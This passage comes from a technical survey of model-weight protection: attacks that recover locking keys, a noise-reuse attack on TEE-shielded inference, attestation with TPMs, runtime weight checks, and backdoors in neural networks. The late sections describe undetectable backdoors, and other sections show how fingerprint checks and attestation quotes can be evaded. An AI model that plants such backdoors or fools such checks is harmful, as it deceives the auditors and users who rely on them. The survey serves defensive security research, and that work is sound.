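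Step 2 can fail if a layer has more neurons than an earlier one, or if many earlier neurons are inactive, because there may be no input change that affects one neuron alone. The attacker then replaces each unknown sign with an adjustable number between −1 and 1 and trains only those numbers until the locked network's outputs match the working copy's. Rounding each number to −1 or 1 gives a guess at the remaining bits.

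To check the guessed key, the attacker calculates where the next layer's boundaries should be and queries the working copy near them. The output bends at most of those places if the key is right. If it almost never does, the attacker tries changing the bits they are least sure of.

Li and colleagues tested a two-layer network and LeNet, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits. They tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The full attack recovered every key bit in all twelve settings. The "training alone" column gives the share of bits recovered by adjusting all the signs at once.

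| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, wrong keys | Bits found by training alone | Time for full attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 100.0% | 0.18 s | 156 |
| Two-layer | 64 | 98.1% | 10.4% | 93.8% | 0.25 s | 252 |
| Two-layer | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 87.6% | 0.35 s | 444 |
| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 6.48 s | 1,166 |
| LeNet | 64 | 99.0% | 49.9% | 96.9% | 7.49 s | 1,262 |
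| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 85.9% | 10.02 s | 1,464 |
| ResNet-18 | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 57.8% | 256 s | 17,296 |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 58.6% | 347 s | 28,096 |
| ResNet-18 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 56.6% | 1,247 s | 122,744 |
| Vision transformer | 64 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 56.2% | 954 s | 12,864 |
| Vision transformer | 128 | 98.9% | 98.4% | 54.7% | 1,445 s | 18,912 |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 54.6% | 6,705 s | 95,808 |

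The slowest run took less than two hours on one graphics card. The largest number of queries, 122,744, would take about 34 hours at one per second. Training alone did little better than guessing on the larger networks, so success there depended on testing the bits layer by layer.

The attacker needs so few queries because the file already contains everything except the signs. Li and colleagues cite attacks that, without the file, need more than two million queries to partly reconstruct a network with fewer than 1,000 neurons.

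A deployer could make the attack harder by returning only a category label, since a tiny step across a boundary rarely changes the label. Language models also mostly use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their outputs have no sharp bend to find. Neither is a reliable defence, because other researchers have since recovered small ReLU networks from labels alone, and in the LLA tests, training recovered up to all of the sign bits in language models.

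Li and colleagues argue that the attack extends to locks that use another arithmetic operation, alter single weights or protect convolutional layers, because an attacker can still test each piece of the key separately. They didn't run the attack on those locks. As a remedy, they suggested making key bits interact inside the accelerator, which they later did in LLA.

### Why wrong keys hardly affected the larger networks

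With wrong keys, ResNet-18 kept at least 94.9% accuracy and the vision transformer at least 98.0%. A thief could have used either model without attacking the key. Yet Chakraborty and colleagues had reported that HPNN models lose 73 to 80 percentage points without the key.

The likely explanation is the number of neurons each key bit controls. Li and colleagues assigned one neuron to each bit. The usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has about 557,000 neurons, counting every position in every channel. About 98 bits of a random 196-bit key are wrong, which affects roughly one neuron in 5,700. In the two-layer network, a 128-bit key protects 64 neurons in each layer, including every neuron in the second.

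HPNN's flipping units are part of the accelerator, which can use the same unit for many neurons. One key bit can then affect thousands of neurons, so a wrong key does far more damage. But sharing units wouldn't make the key harder to recover, because an attacker could test each bit on whichever of its neurons is easiest to isolate. If the accelerator used the same bits in every layer, the first layer might reveal most of the key.

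A low wrong-key accuracy is therefore poor evidence of security. The 128-bit lock on the two-layer network had the lowest in the table, 7.5%, but the attack broke it in about a third of a second.

### Reused noise in partial TEE protection

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) considers an attacker who controls everything on the machine except the TEE. The paper's main target is a scheme based on TransLinkGuard, which shuffles a language model's weights and keeps the permutations secret in the TEE.

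The GPU holds shuffled weights, so the TEE has to shuffle the activations to match before sending them. To hide the order, the TEE adds random noise m to the activations before shuffling them. The GPU multiplies the result by the shuffled weights, and the TEE subtracts the noise's contribution, mW, from the product.

The noise hides the order if it is new every time. But multiplying new noise m by the weights W takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE was meant to avoid. For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, it takes about 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token. A practical system would instead prepare a few noise vectors and their products with W in advance, then mix them in random proportions. With ten vectors, the calculation takes 0.23 milliseconds.

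All the noise then lies in the same ten-dimensional space, although the activations have 14,336 dimensions. In a small example with three positions, the shuffled noise is always a multiple of (1, 2, 1). The attacker sends zeros to the TEE's masking step and gets back pure noise, such as (3, 6, 3), which reveals the pattern. They send (1, 0, 0) next and get back (5, 10, 6). Subtracting five times the pattern leaves (0, 0, 1), so the shuffle moves the first position to the third.

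On the real model, about ten queries reveal the noise, and another 14,336 reveal where each position is moved. Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's secrets in about 6.2 minutes, so recovering all 32 layers in sequence would take a little over three hours. One layer of a model with 405 billion weights took about 101 minutes. The attacker gets the exact weights and doesn't need a related public model. The unlocked copy scored 82.34% on a maths test, the same as the protected model, and ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18.

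Mixing a random subset of the prepared vectors doesn't help, because the noise stays in the same space. Using more vectors only makes the attack take longer, and a TEE with 128 megabytes can hold at most about 56 per layer. Fresh noise would prevent the attack, but generating it raised the wait for the first word from 3.6 seconds to 187. Saini and colleagues attacked a simulation of the protocol that used a shortcut they argue any fast version would need, so the result applies to systems that take this shortcut.

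The same weakness affects how Soter and TSQP, two other TEE-based systems, check the GPU's calculations. Both mix test inputs with known answers into the real data. Soter builds its tests from ten prepared vectors, so an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and alter everything else. A deployer that relied on such checks to keep unapproved weights off its machines could miss a substitution.

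### Training a replacement for hidden layers

A thief who can't unlock part of a model can replace that part by distillation, as described for LLA. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this on language models with a few layers hidden in secure hardware and the rest readable. The developer controls the secure hardware, and the attacker is someone at the customer's site.

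The attacker replaces the missing layers with randomly initialised layers of the same shape and trains them on the model's answers to 51,000 questions and instructions. The table shows the copy's average test performance as a share of the original model's when the attacker trained all the layers.

| Model | Last layer hidden | First layers hidden | All layers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
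| Llama 2 7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

Hiding only the first layers, which hold between 2.5% and 6.25% of the weights, worked about as well as hiding everything. The copies that reached about 22% had learned almost nothing. They scored close to zero on maths, programming and factual questions, and most of their remaining points came from multiple-choice tests, where guessing can earn points. With 500,000 examples, the Llama 2 7B copy improved from 86.5% to 96.9% when only the last layer was hidden, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% when only the first layer was hidden.

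The position of the hidden layer matters because every later layer depends on what the first layers produce, so small errors there can spread through the whole model. Huang and colleagues support this with a proof about a simplified, infinitely deep network, but the experiments are better evidence for real models. The safe region varies by model. Hiding any one of roughly the first fourteen layers worked well in Llama 2 7B, while only the very first layers worked in Phi-2.

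The attack is a weak test of hiding a whole model, because it amounts to training a language model from scratch on 51,000 examples. A real thief would start from a capable public model and train it on the stolen answers. As with LLA, the thief might also start from public or nearly correct weights instead of random layers.

A thief can also use distillation to copy a model without ever seeing its weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) says that preventing this requires entirely different defences from those that protect weights. One approach is to alter the model's answers so that they remain useful to customers but are less useful for training a copy. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that whether one such defence counts as effective depends on the assumed attacker. They recommend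 stating how many queries the attacker can make, how much other data the attacker has and how the attacker can use the service.

### Which failures a better key would fix

A longer key wouldn't have protected HPNN. A 196-bit key has about 10⁵⁹ possible values, but the attacker can check its bits in small groups, so each additional bit may add only a few queries. TaylorMLP and the scaling and shuffling schemes also fail because of their algebra, since an attacker can undo them by dividing two published numbers or comparing two directions. Storing the secrets in a better TPM or HSM doesn't prevent these attacks.

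The attack on precomputed noise succeeds because the system reuses secret material. Fresh randomness prevents it but slows the system, as described above. ArrowCloak has a similar fault, because one secret vector disguises every column. Collapse benefits from reuse that is harder to avoid, because each new key disguises the same weights again. An attacker who keeps the old copies may therefore learn more with each key change. Standard encryption with a fresh data key for each file avoids this problem, because comparing the encrypted copies reveals nothing useful.

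Distillation affects any model that people can query, however well the deployer protects the weights. To limit it, the deployer has to control the service, for example by limiting each customer's queries or withholding detailed output scores. Withholding scores would also hinder the attack on HPNN.

### Whether joint training made a difference

In their tests of HPNN, Li and colleagues trained every network with its key in place, and the attack still recovered every bit of the key. Where the equivalence described earlier holds, adding the same sign flips after training instead would leave the attacker's chances unchanged. Sign flips added after training also failed in the LLA tests.

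In the fine-tuning comparison, Deep-Lock, which is added after training, did better than HPNN, which is trained in. But Deep-Lock scrambles every bit of every weight, while HPNN changes at most one sign per neuron. That difference is enough to explain the result. Alam and Mukhopadhyay also took HPNN's figures from the earlier paper instead of testing both locks on the same network.

No published study appears to lock the same model both by training the key in and by adding it afterwards, then run the same attacks on each version. El Feghali and colleagues came closest when they applied a key to both an ordinary language model and a jointly trained one, but they compared the models' performance, not their resistance to attack. For HPNN's sign flips, such a test would mostly confirm what the algebra already shows. It would be more informative for Tiered Language Models or EdgePro, where the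 key affects what the network learns.

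## Proving which weights and which chip are in use

A lock gives outsiders no evidence about which weights a deployer is running. A customer who pays for one model may get a cheaper one, and an auditor who tested a model in March can't tell whether the deployer still uses it in June. Checking from outside the machine requires attestation. The deployer is now the one likely to cheat, and it has administrator rights and physical access to every server.

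### From a weight file to a signed quote

The outsider, or someone acting for them, is the verifier. The verifier needs a reference value, the hash of the approved weights, from a trusted source such as the model's developer or an auditor. The check then runs as follows.

1. The server starts and records its software in the TPM's registers, up to and including the program that loads the model.
2. The loader reads the weights into memory and computes their hash, h.
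3. The loader extends a TPM register with h. If the register held zeros, it now holds H(0 ‖ h).
4. The verifier sends a nonce, which is a fresh random number.
5. The TPM returns a quote that covers the register values and the nonce.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, calculates what the registers should contain, and compares.

Without the nonce, a deployer could save a quote from a day when the server ran the approved weights and send it again later.

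The loader should hash the copy of the weights in memory that it is about to use, because the file on disk could change between being hashed and being loaded. For large models, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing each layer separately and combining the results in a Merkle tree, which hashes pairs of hashes together until one remains. Several processor cores can then share the work.

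The verifier can't rely on the weight register alone. The TPM accepts whatever value the host sends, so a malicious loader could extend the register with the approved hash and then load something else. The other registers have to show that the server started a loader the verifier has examined. The verifier also needs a log of what the server loaded and in what order. If the server loaded model A and then model B, the register holds H(H(0 ‖ h_A) ‖ h_B), which matches neither model's reference value.

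The result of a check also has to have consequences. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that attestation does nothing for security if the verifier only logs the results where nobody looks. The key brokers described earlier can withhold a decryption key, but if a deployer holds its own key, a customer or regulator needs something else to withhold, such as payment or a licence.

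### Tying a key to one chip

A quote is weak evidence unless the attestation key is inside a genuine TPM. In the usual procedure, the host sends a certificate authority the public half of that key and the certificate for the TPM's endorsement key. The authority replies with an encrypted challenge that only this TPM can decrypt, and only while it has the attestation key loaded. When the host returns the decrypted challenge, the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

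The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes a variant that also reports the TPM's firmware version. The verifier generates a temporary secret key and encrypts it to the endorsement key. The TPM imports it and uses it to authenticate a statement that identifies the attestation key and gives the firmware version. The host never sees the temporary key, so it can't forge the statement. The verifier can then reject firmware with known flaws, but an attacker who has already extracted the endorsement key can still report any version.

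A TPM can certify the key that protects a model. Attributes in the key's public area indicate whether the key can leave the TPM, whether it can move to a different parent key, and whether the TPM generated its secret part. The key's name is a hash of this public area. According to tpm2-tools' *tpm2_certify(1)*, anyone whose copy of the public area matches the certified name knows that the values in it are correct. If the verifier supplies a nonce before the TPM creates the key, a related command can also prove that the key is new.

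However, this certificate covers the wrapping key, not the data key that decrypts the weights. The verifier learns that one wrapped copy of the data key opens only on this chip, but other copies may exist because packaging software creates the key outside the TPM. The same is true of a sealed seed for HPNN's sign flips. To conclude that a model runs on only one chip, the verifier must also trust the packaging software to wrap the key for no other chip and erase its own copy, and trust the host to keep the released key private.

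The endorsement key also identifies only the TPM, not the computer that contains it. A deployer could run an unapproved server and forward the verifier's challenges to the TPM in an approved one. The Trusted Computing Group uses platform certificates to show which TPM belongs in which device, but the verifier still needs assurance that its connection ends at that device.

### Binding an output to a quote

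Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, extends the quote to cover an AI system's action. The system's software produces a signed record of the action, who authorised it and the outcome. Sokolov combines a hash of the outcome with the verifier's nonce and puts the result in the part of the quote reserved for outside data, so changing the outcome afterwards invalidates the quote.

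| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved state, fresh nonce | Accepted |
| A different model digest in the register | Signature valid, but the registers don't match |
| An old quote in reply to a new nonce | Rejected as out of date |
| An altered outcome with a genuine quote | Rejected |

The experiment used a software TPM, an ordinary program that imitates the chip, so it had no hardware root of trust. It also extended the register with a labelled stand-in digest instead of the hash of a model file. The action record was artificial, and the verifier didn't check a chain of certificates back to a manufacturer. Sokolov acknowledges all of this and presents the work as a demonstration that the protocol is feasible. The four results follow from how TPM quotes work, so they mainly confirm that the parts of the protocol work together.

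Even on real hardware, such a quote would not prove that the output came from the measured weights. A deployer could load the approved model, generate the answer with a different model on another machine, and have the TPM sign a hash of that answer. Sokolov writes that a reviewer could trace an output to an attested platform without relying on the operator's word, but this seems right only if the measured software controls what the TPM signs and nobody with root can interfere with that software.

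A verifier who has the weights could instead rerun the prompt and compare the answers. Most language models choose words partly at random, so the verifier would need the sampling settings and the state of the random-number generator. Sokolov points out that parallel hardware can also round differently when it adds numbers in a different order, so the rerun has to use the same numerical software and hardware.

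A quote also doesn't cover anything that happens to the weights after the loader hashes them. It covers only one machine, so it gives no evidence about whether the deployer has other servers or whether anyone has stolen a copy of the weights.

Signing every answer with a TPM would also be slow. The Infineon SLB9672 described earlier takes 77 milliseconds per RSA operation, so it could sign about 13 quotes per second. Sharif's proposal avoids this delay by using a separate signing key. A deployment record links that key to the hash of the weights and the hardware evidence, and the serving software uses the key to sign hashes of each prompt and output. The deployer has to keep the key where only the approved software can use it, since anyone who copies it can sign answers from any model.

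### Attesting the computation itself

Running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) provides most of the evidence needed to show that an answer came from particular weights, because the attested program computes the answer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a three-stage protocol that links a model's benchmark results to the answers its users receive.

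1. A TEE receives the encrypted model and quantises it, meaning that it stores the weights at lower precision. It publishes an attestation containing the hashes of both versions.
2. Another TEE runs the auditor's tests on the quantised model. Its attestation links the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the result.
3. A third TEE loads the model for users and stops if the hash doesn't match the earlier attestations. With each answer, it returns an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

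The model's provider and the auditor each encrypt their files to a temporary key generated inside the TEE, so the auditor never sees the weights and the provider never sees the test questions. A deployer that holds the weights can take the provider's role.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with AWS Nitro Enclaves and a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with the same number of CPU cores outside it and with a GPU running the 16-bit model.

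| | Enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but their own prices give a ratio of about 48. The lower figure matches the ratio for the processor without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubles the cost, and the rest of the difference comes from not using a GPU. They expect the overhead to fall to about five times with a GPU that supports confidential computing.

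The protocol also lets a provider deploy the full model and offer the audit of the quantised one as an approximation. The first attestation proves how the TEE made the quantised version, but the two may behave differently. Their MMLU scores differ by 7.5 percentage points, although the tests also allowed different amounts of text. Sharif cites research in which attackers made models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantised, with a success rate of 88.7%. An auditor would do better to test the version that users get.

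Verifiers of the prototype have to trust AWS, which supplies the TEE and runs the machines. A deployer with its own data centre has the physical access that attacks such as TEE.fail require, so attestations from its own machines deserve more suspicion than those from machines it rents.

### Checking the weights while the model runs

Someone with root access could change the weights after the loader has hashed them, so other schemes check the model repeatedly during use. *DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the first of these for neural networks. In this scheme, the device's manufacturer holds the secrets and wants its hardware to run only models it has authorised.

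The manufacturer fine-tunes each model to carry a fingerprint specific to the device, by minimising

L₀ + γ · mean((f − Xw)²)

L₀ is the ordinary loss, w is a list of averaged weights from a chosen layer, X is a secret matrix, f is the fingerprint and γ sets the strength of the second term. For each bit of the device's code, training pushes a secret weighted sum of w towards +1 or −1. During use, a TEE copies the marked layers, computes the sums and stops the model if any bit is wrong.

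In tests on four image classifiers, the fingerprint changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The marked layers held 10% to 13% of each model's weights. Checking the fingerprint every 100 images added 7.2% to running time on an Intel processor with SGX and 4.4% on a simulated GPU with a TEE, since no such GPU existed at the time. The main weakness is that an attacker can alter the unmarked layers without affecting the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues shuffle the weights in memory to hide the marked ones, which helps against large random changes but much less against small ones.

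Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, adapt the idea to language models on phones and similar devices. They put the signature in each block's activations on a secret set of inputs, so a TEE can check a few blocks without running the whole model. If the model has L blocks, the TEE checks k of them at a time and an attacker has altered t, the chance of missing the change in r checks is

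(C(L − t, k) / C(L, k))^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For a Llama 3 model with 28 blocks, of which an attacker has altered two, a check of two random blocks misses both 86% of the time. Ten checks, one for every 100 tokens in a 1,000-token conversation, miss them 22% of the time. For Phi-4, with six of 40 blocks per check, the figure is 4%. The formula assumes that any alteration to a block spoils its signature.

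All the authorised models matched every signature bit, while an unauthorised model with the same design as one of them matched 78.47%, which is high for a model without the signature. The settings appear to give the whole model only 20 bits, so an unauthorised model would have about four wrong. If those four are in different blocks, a check of four of the 32 blocks would miss them all 57% of the time, so the model could generate a few hundred tokens before the TEE stopped it. The checks increased the time per token by 19.6% for 4-bit models and 16.8% for 8-bit ones.

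*TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) checks a model without marking it. The verifier has a clean copy of the model and sends the device's TEE a random token and a secret seed. The TEE uses the seed to make temporary changes to several hundred weights, the device runs the model once, and the TEE hashes the last hidden layer's values and the output probabilities. The verifier does the same with its copy and compares the hashes. The seed changes each time, so an attacker can't prepare the answers in advance.

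This caught every attack that Alsharkawy and colleagues carried out on RoBERTa and two GPT-2 models, including backdoors and flips of one to three carefully chosen bits. The abstract claims reliable detection of single-bit changes, but when the bits were chosen at random, the tests detected one flip only about 70% of the time and seven flips 100% of the time. This is possibly because a single token uses only one row of the table that turns tokens into numbers, which holds about 31% of the weights in RoBERTa's base version. If so, a backdoor confined to the row for a rare word would nearly always go undetected. The comparison also requires the verifier's computer to round exactly as the device does.

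| System | Models tested | Detection | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAttest | Four image classifiers | Rejects models without the fingerprint; can miss changes to unmarked layers | 7.2% on a processor, 4.4% on a simulated GPU |
| AttestLLM | Six language models, 1 to 15 billion weights | 78% to 96% for two altered blocks over 1,000 tokens | 16.8% to 19.6% |
| TrustSeed | RoBERTa and two GPT-2 models | All attacks carried out; about 70% for one random bit flip | One run of the model, 7 to 127 times faster than hashing all of it |

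An attacker with enough memory might keep a clean copy of the model for the checks and run a different one for users. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues rely on moving data around in memory and separately checking the program's execution. Alsharkawy and colleagues expect such an attacker to answer too slowly, which seems less certain on a large server than on a small device.

A deployer that holds the secrets can use any of these systems to detect intruders who tamper with its models. But outsiders can't then rely on them, because the deployer could put its fingerprint on any model. An outside verifier would have to control the fingerprint or, with TrustSeed, have a full copy of the weights, which many deployers would refuse to provide.

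### Linking the hashes of different versions

Locking a model, quantising it or giving it a new key changes the file's hash. The file then no longer matches the reference value, even when the right key makes the model compute exactly what it did before.

For an encrypted model, the loader can hash the decrypted weights, which stay the same whichever key protects the file. With a key-dependent lock, the unlocked weights may never appear in memory. The loader can then hash only the locked file, which isn't enough to establish what the machine computes. For example, the public and private versions of a Tiered Language Model share one file. The measurement therefore has to cover the key as well, perhaps by extending a register with the key's hash. Using the hash this way is safe if the key is long and random.

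The verifier then needs a signed record that connects each version to the one it came from. Sharif's draft specifies such a record for quantising. The record contains the hashes of the source and quantised weights, the method, the name and hash of the conversion tool, the rounding errors in each layer, and a hash of the source model's own record. The draft is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It expires on 2 October 2026 and doesn't cover locks. A record for a locked model would probably need the same entries plus a hash of the key.

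A signature proves only who vouches for the connection between the locked file and the original weights. Someone with the locked file and the key can test that connection by undoing the sign flips or swaps and hashing the result. This test fails for LLA because its rotation leaves small rounding errors, which change the hash. If the verifier isn't allowed to see the weights or the key, a TEE could apply the lock and attest to the hashes of the weights before and after, as Schnabl and colleagues do for quantising.

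These records can also help a thief, because Sharif's format includes a hash of each source layer. A thief with an HPNN file could use the hashes to test guesses at the key one layer at a time. A layer with 20 protected neurons has only about a million possible keys, so the thief could find the right one without oracle access. Mixing a secret random value into each hash prevents this, and the deployer can give that value to the auditor.

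After re-keying, the deployer needs a new record that links the new locked file to the same source. Verifiers also have to remove the old file's hash from their approved list, or a server running the old file with a leaked key will still pass verification.

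## Checking what the key does to the model

A valid quote can show that a server loaded a particular locked file with a particular key. It doesn't show how the resulting model behaves, and a deployer or auditor may want to check three claims about that:

1. With the right key, the model is the one that somebody evaluated.
2. Without the key, the model fails.
3. The key unlocks nothing else, such as a hidden ability or a way to switch off the model's safeguards.

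### Comparing the unlocked model with the original

Post-hoc injection starts from a finished model, so an auditor who has the original weights W, the locked file and the key can undo the lock and compare the result with W. Undoing sign flips and swaps restores W exactly. Undoing KeyObf's scaling is guaranteed to do so only if each factor is a power of two, such as 0.25. With other factors, such as 0.3, multiplying a weight and later dividing it can change its last digits.

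Rotations cause larger errors. For example, a rotation like LLA's replaces the weights 100 and 0.1 with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, which gives 70.78 and 70.64. A file that keeps three significant digits stores these as 70.8 and 70.6, and rotating those back gives 99.98 and 0.14. The large weight has hardly changed, but the small one is about 40% too big. LLA deliberately mixes outliers with ordinary weights, so the auditor would have to judge errors against the largest weights in the mix.

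A tolerance that generous would leave room for small deliberate changes. The auditor can avoid this by applying the lock to W again instead of undoing it. With the same key, random signs, number format and order of operations, the locking software should produce exactly the same file as the deployer's. Any difference means that the deployer started from other weights or changed something afterwards.

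The unlocked model's outputs may differ slightly from the original's because of rounding. The auditor can measure this by running both models on the same prompts and comparing their scores for each possible next token. Comparing outputs is also the main option for an auditor who can query both models but can't see their weights. If the models' answers agree on 10,000 randomly drawn prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most about 0.03% of prompts drawn the same way. But a model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a 128-bit password would almost certainly pass this test, so comparing weights gives much stronger evidence.

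### Evaluating a model that has no original

A model trained jointly with its key may have no unkeyed original to compare it with. An HPNN file and its key define an ordinary network with the same outputs, but nobody has evaluated that network unless they have evaluated the keyed model. The auditor therefore has to test the keyed model itself and, for a Tiered Language Model, test the public version separately. The evaluated model can then serve as the original for later copies. For example, if the deployer re-keys an HPNN model by negating rows, the auditor can use algebra to check the new file against the evaluated one.

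*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to evaluate a language model without seeing its weights. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private numbers. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as the model's loss on ordinary text or on examples of refusals, and which scores are acceptable. The trainer then publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test examples only after this, so the trainer can't adjust the weights to suit them. Finally, the trainer runs the model on the examples and proves its score.

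Producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times cover only the main operations, on inputs of 512 word fragments. The proof applies to a copy of the model with weights rounded to integers. This copy may behave slightly differently from the version users get. Liang and colleagues didn't test locked models. For those, the trainer would have to commit to the key as well as the weights, and the proof would have to include the step that applies the key.

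### Evidence from the training run

Testing a finished model can't establish which data the developer used, or whether the developer also trained the model to respond to a second key. Checking either requires evidence from training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model produced a given answer, proofs that the trainer carried out each step correctly, and proofs that the training had a particular property, such as a privacy safeguard.

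Proving every step is very slow. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes per step for the image classifier VGG-11. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose a record that takes less computation to produce. At each step, their software hashes the training data, the optimiser's internal state and a compressed version of the weights, and adds the hashes to a signed chain. It also repeats a random sample of steps, about 1% in the main tests, to check that the declared procedure gives the recorded result. A verifier can use the record to check whether the trainer used a particular piece of text. The method works with any training step that depends only on its recorded inputs, so it could probably cover a step that applies a key.

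| Evidence | What it can show | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | The trainer carried out every step correctly | About 15 minutes per step for VGG-11 |
| Liang and colleagues' proof | The committed model gets a certain score on data the auditor chose afterwards | 41 to 131 seconds for the main operations |
| Training Witnesses | The run probably followed the declared procedure on the recorded data | At most 19% more time and 11% more memory for a model with 2.02 billion weights |

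Repeating 1% of the steps detected nearly all data tampering large enough to matter, in tests that spread the altered data evenly through the run. A change confined to one step would be harder to catch. For example, the trainer could edit the weights directly and record the edited version as the result of an ordinary step. If only repeating that step can expose the edit, the chance of catching it is 1%, compared with a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false steps. An auditor worried about direct edits would need far more steps repeated.

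The verifier also needs the complete initial state of the run. The practical version reduces overhead by relying on an obfuscated program on the trainer's own machine, and it assumes the trainer can't alter or imitate that program. Running the program in a TEE might be safer.

Evidence about the training steps doesn't show that the provider prepared the data honestly. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) certifies claims about a model relative to a committed dataset, but doesn't cover attacks in which the provider forges that dataset or chooses it freely. For HPNN, there is little reason to prove that the key was used in training, since negating weight rows after training gives an equivalent model.

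### What random wrong keys can show

Researchers usually check that a model fails without its key by trying random wrong keys. Li and colleagues, for example, tried at most 100 in each test of LLA. If 100 random keys all fail, that shows with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of all keys work. Such a test can't rule out even a guessing attack, because if 1% of keys worked, a thief who tried 300 at random would probably find one.

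Testing more random keys would rule out guessing, but thieves don't have to choose keys at random. The attack on the sign-flip version of LLA succeeded even though every random key had failed. A thief can also ignore the key and retrain or replace the locked part of the model.

A security proof, like the one ArrowCloak's designers attempted, would have to show that running the model well without the key is as hard as breaking AES or solving a similar problem. Standard encryption has such proofs, so the auditor only has to check that the deployer used it correctly with a random key. HPNN, LLA and Tiered Language Models have no such proof.

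The most useful evidence for these locks is a list of attacks people have tried, with the resources each one took and the accuracy it reached. The list should include fine-tuning, copying in parts of a related public model, and searching for the key with oracle access. The deployer can then judge whether the likely thieves have the resources for an attack that works.

### How locks resemble backdoors

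A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model and can trigger with a secret. A locked model also behaves differently for someone who has a secret, in this case the key, so checking that the key does nothing except unlock the model amounts to checking for a backdoor.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) uses the same kind of circuit to attack an image classifier and to authenticate its users. The circuit runs alongside the classifier and checks for a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce. In the attack, a signature hidden in the image makes the model give a wrong answer. The authentication scheme requires users to supply a signature to get the classifier's real answer. This scheme is meant to resist people who can only query the model, but a thief who has the model file could remove the circuit.

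Rearranging weights can also hide a second model. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) trained one ResNet-50 to do four image-recognition tasks, each with its own secret permutation of the weights. On every task, its accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of a network trained for that task alone. The key can be as short as a password, because software expands it into the full permutation. An auditor who tests only the key that the deployer declares would learn nothing about models hidden under other keys.

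Guo and colleagues prove that deciding whether some permutation makes a network good at a given task is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Particular models may be easier to check. Their networks stored a separate set of normalisation values for each key, which would reveal the hidden tasks, but other kinds of normalisation avoid this.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

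In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly.

A signature check can act as a backdoor in a model that decides loan applications. The check treats one part of the application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor, because triggering it without the private key would require forging a signature. Someone who inspects the model may notice the check but still can't produce an input that passes it.

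Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and stays unchanged under gradient descent.

They also describe a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple network in which each hidden neuron computes

cos(2π(g·x + b))

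Here g·x means multiplying each entry of g by the matching entry of the input x and adding the results. The values in g and b are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights. The company chooses each g so that it looks random, but g·s is always close to a whole number plus a half for a secret list of numbers s. Adding s to the input moves every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the neuron outputs 0.81. If g·s is 2.5, adding s raises the sum to 2.6, and the output becomes −0.81. When every neuron's output changes sign, the final score does too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

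Distinguishing these values of g from honestly generated ones is as hard as a lattice problem that some modern cryptography relies on. The company tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data. So a proof that it carried out every step correctly would still pass, as would a Training Witnesses record if the company supplied the initial state.

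Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one is honest. Their result covers simple networks whose first layer stays random, and they leave open whether it extends to networks trained in the usual way.

### Where a key can hide in a model

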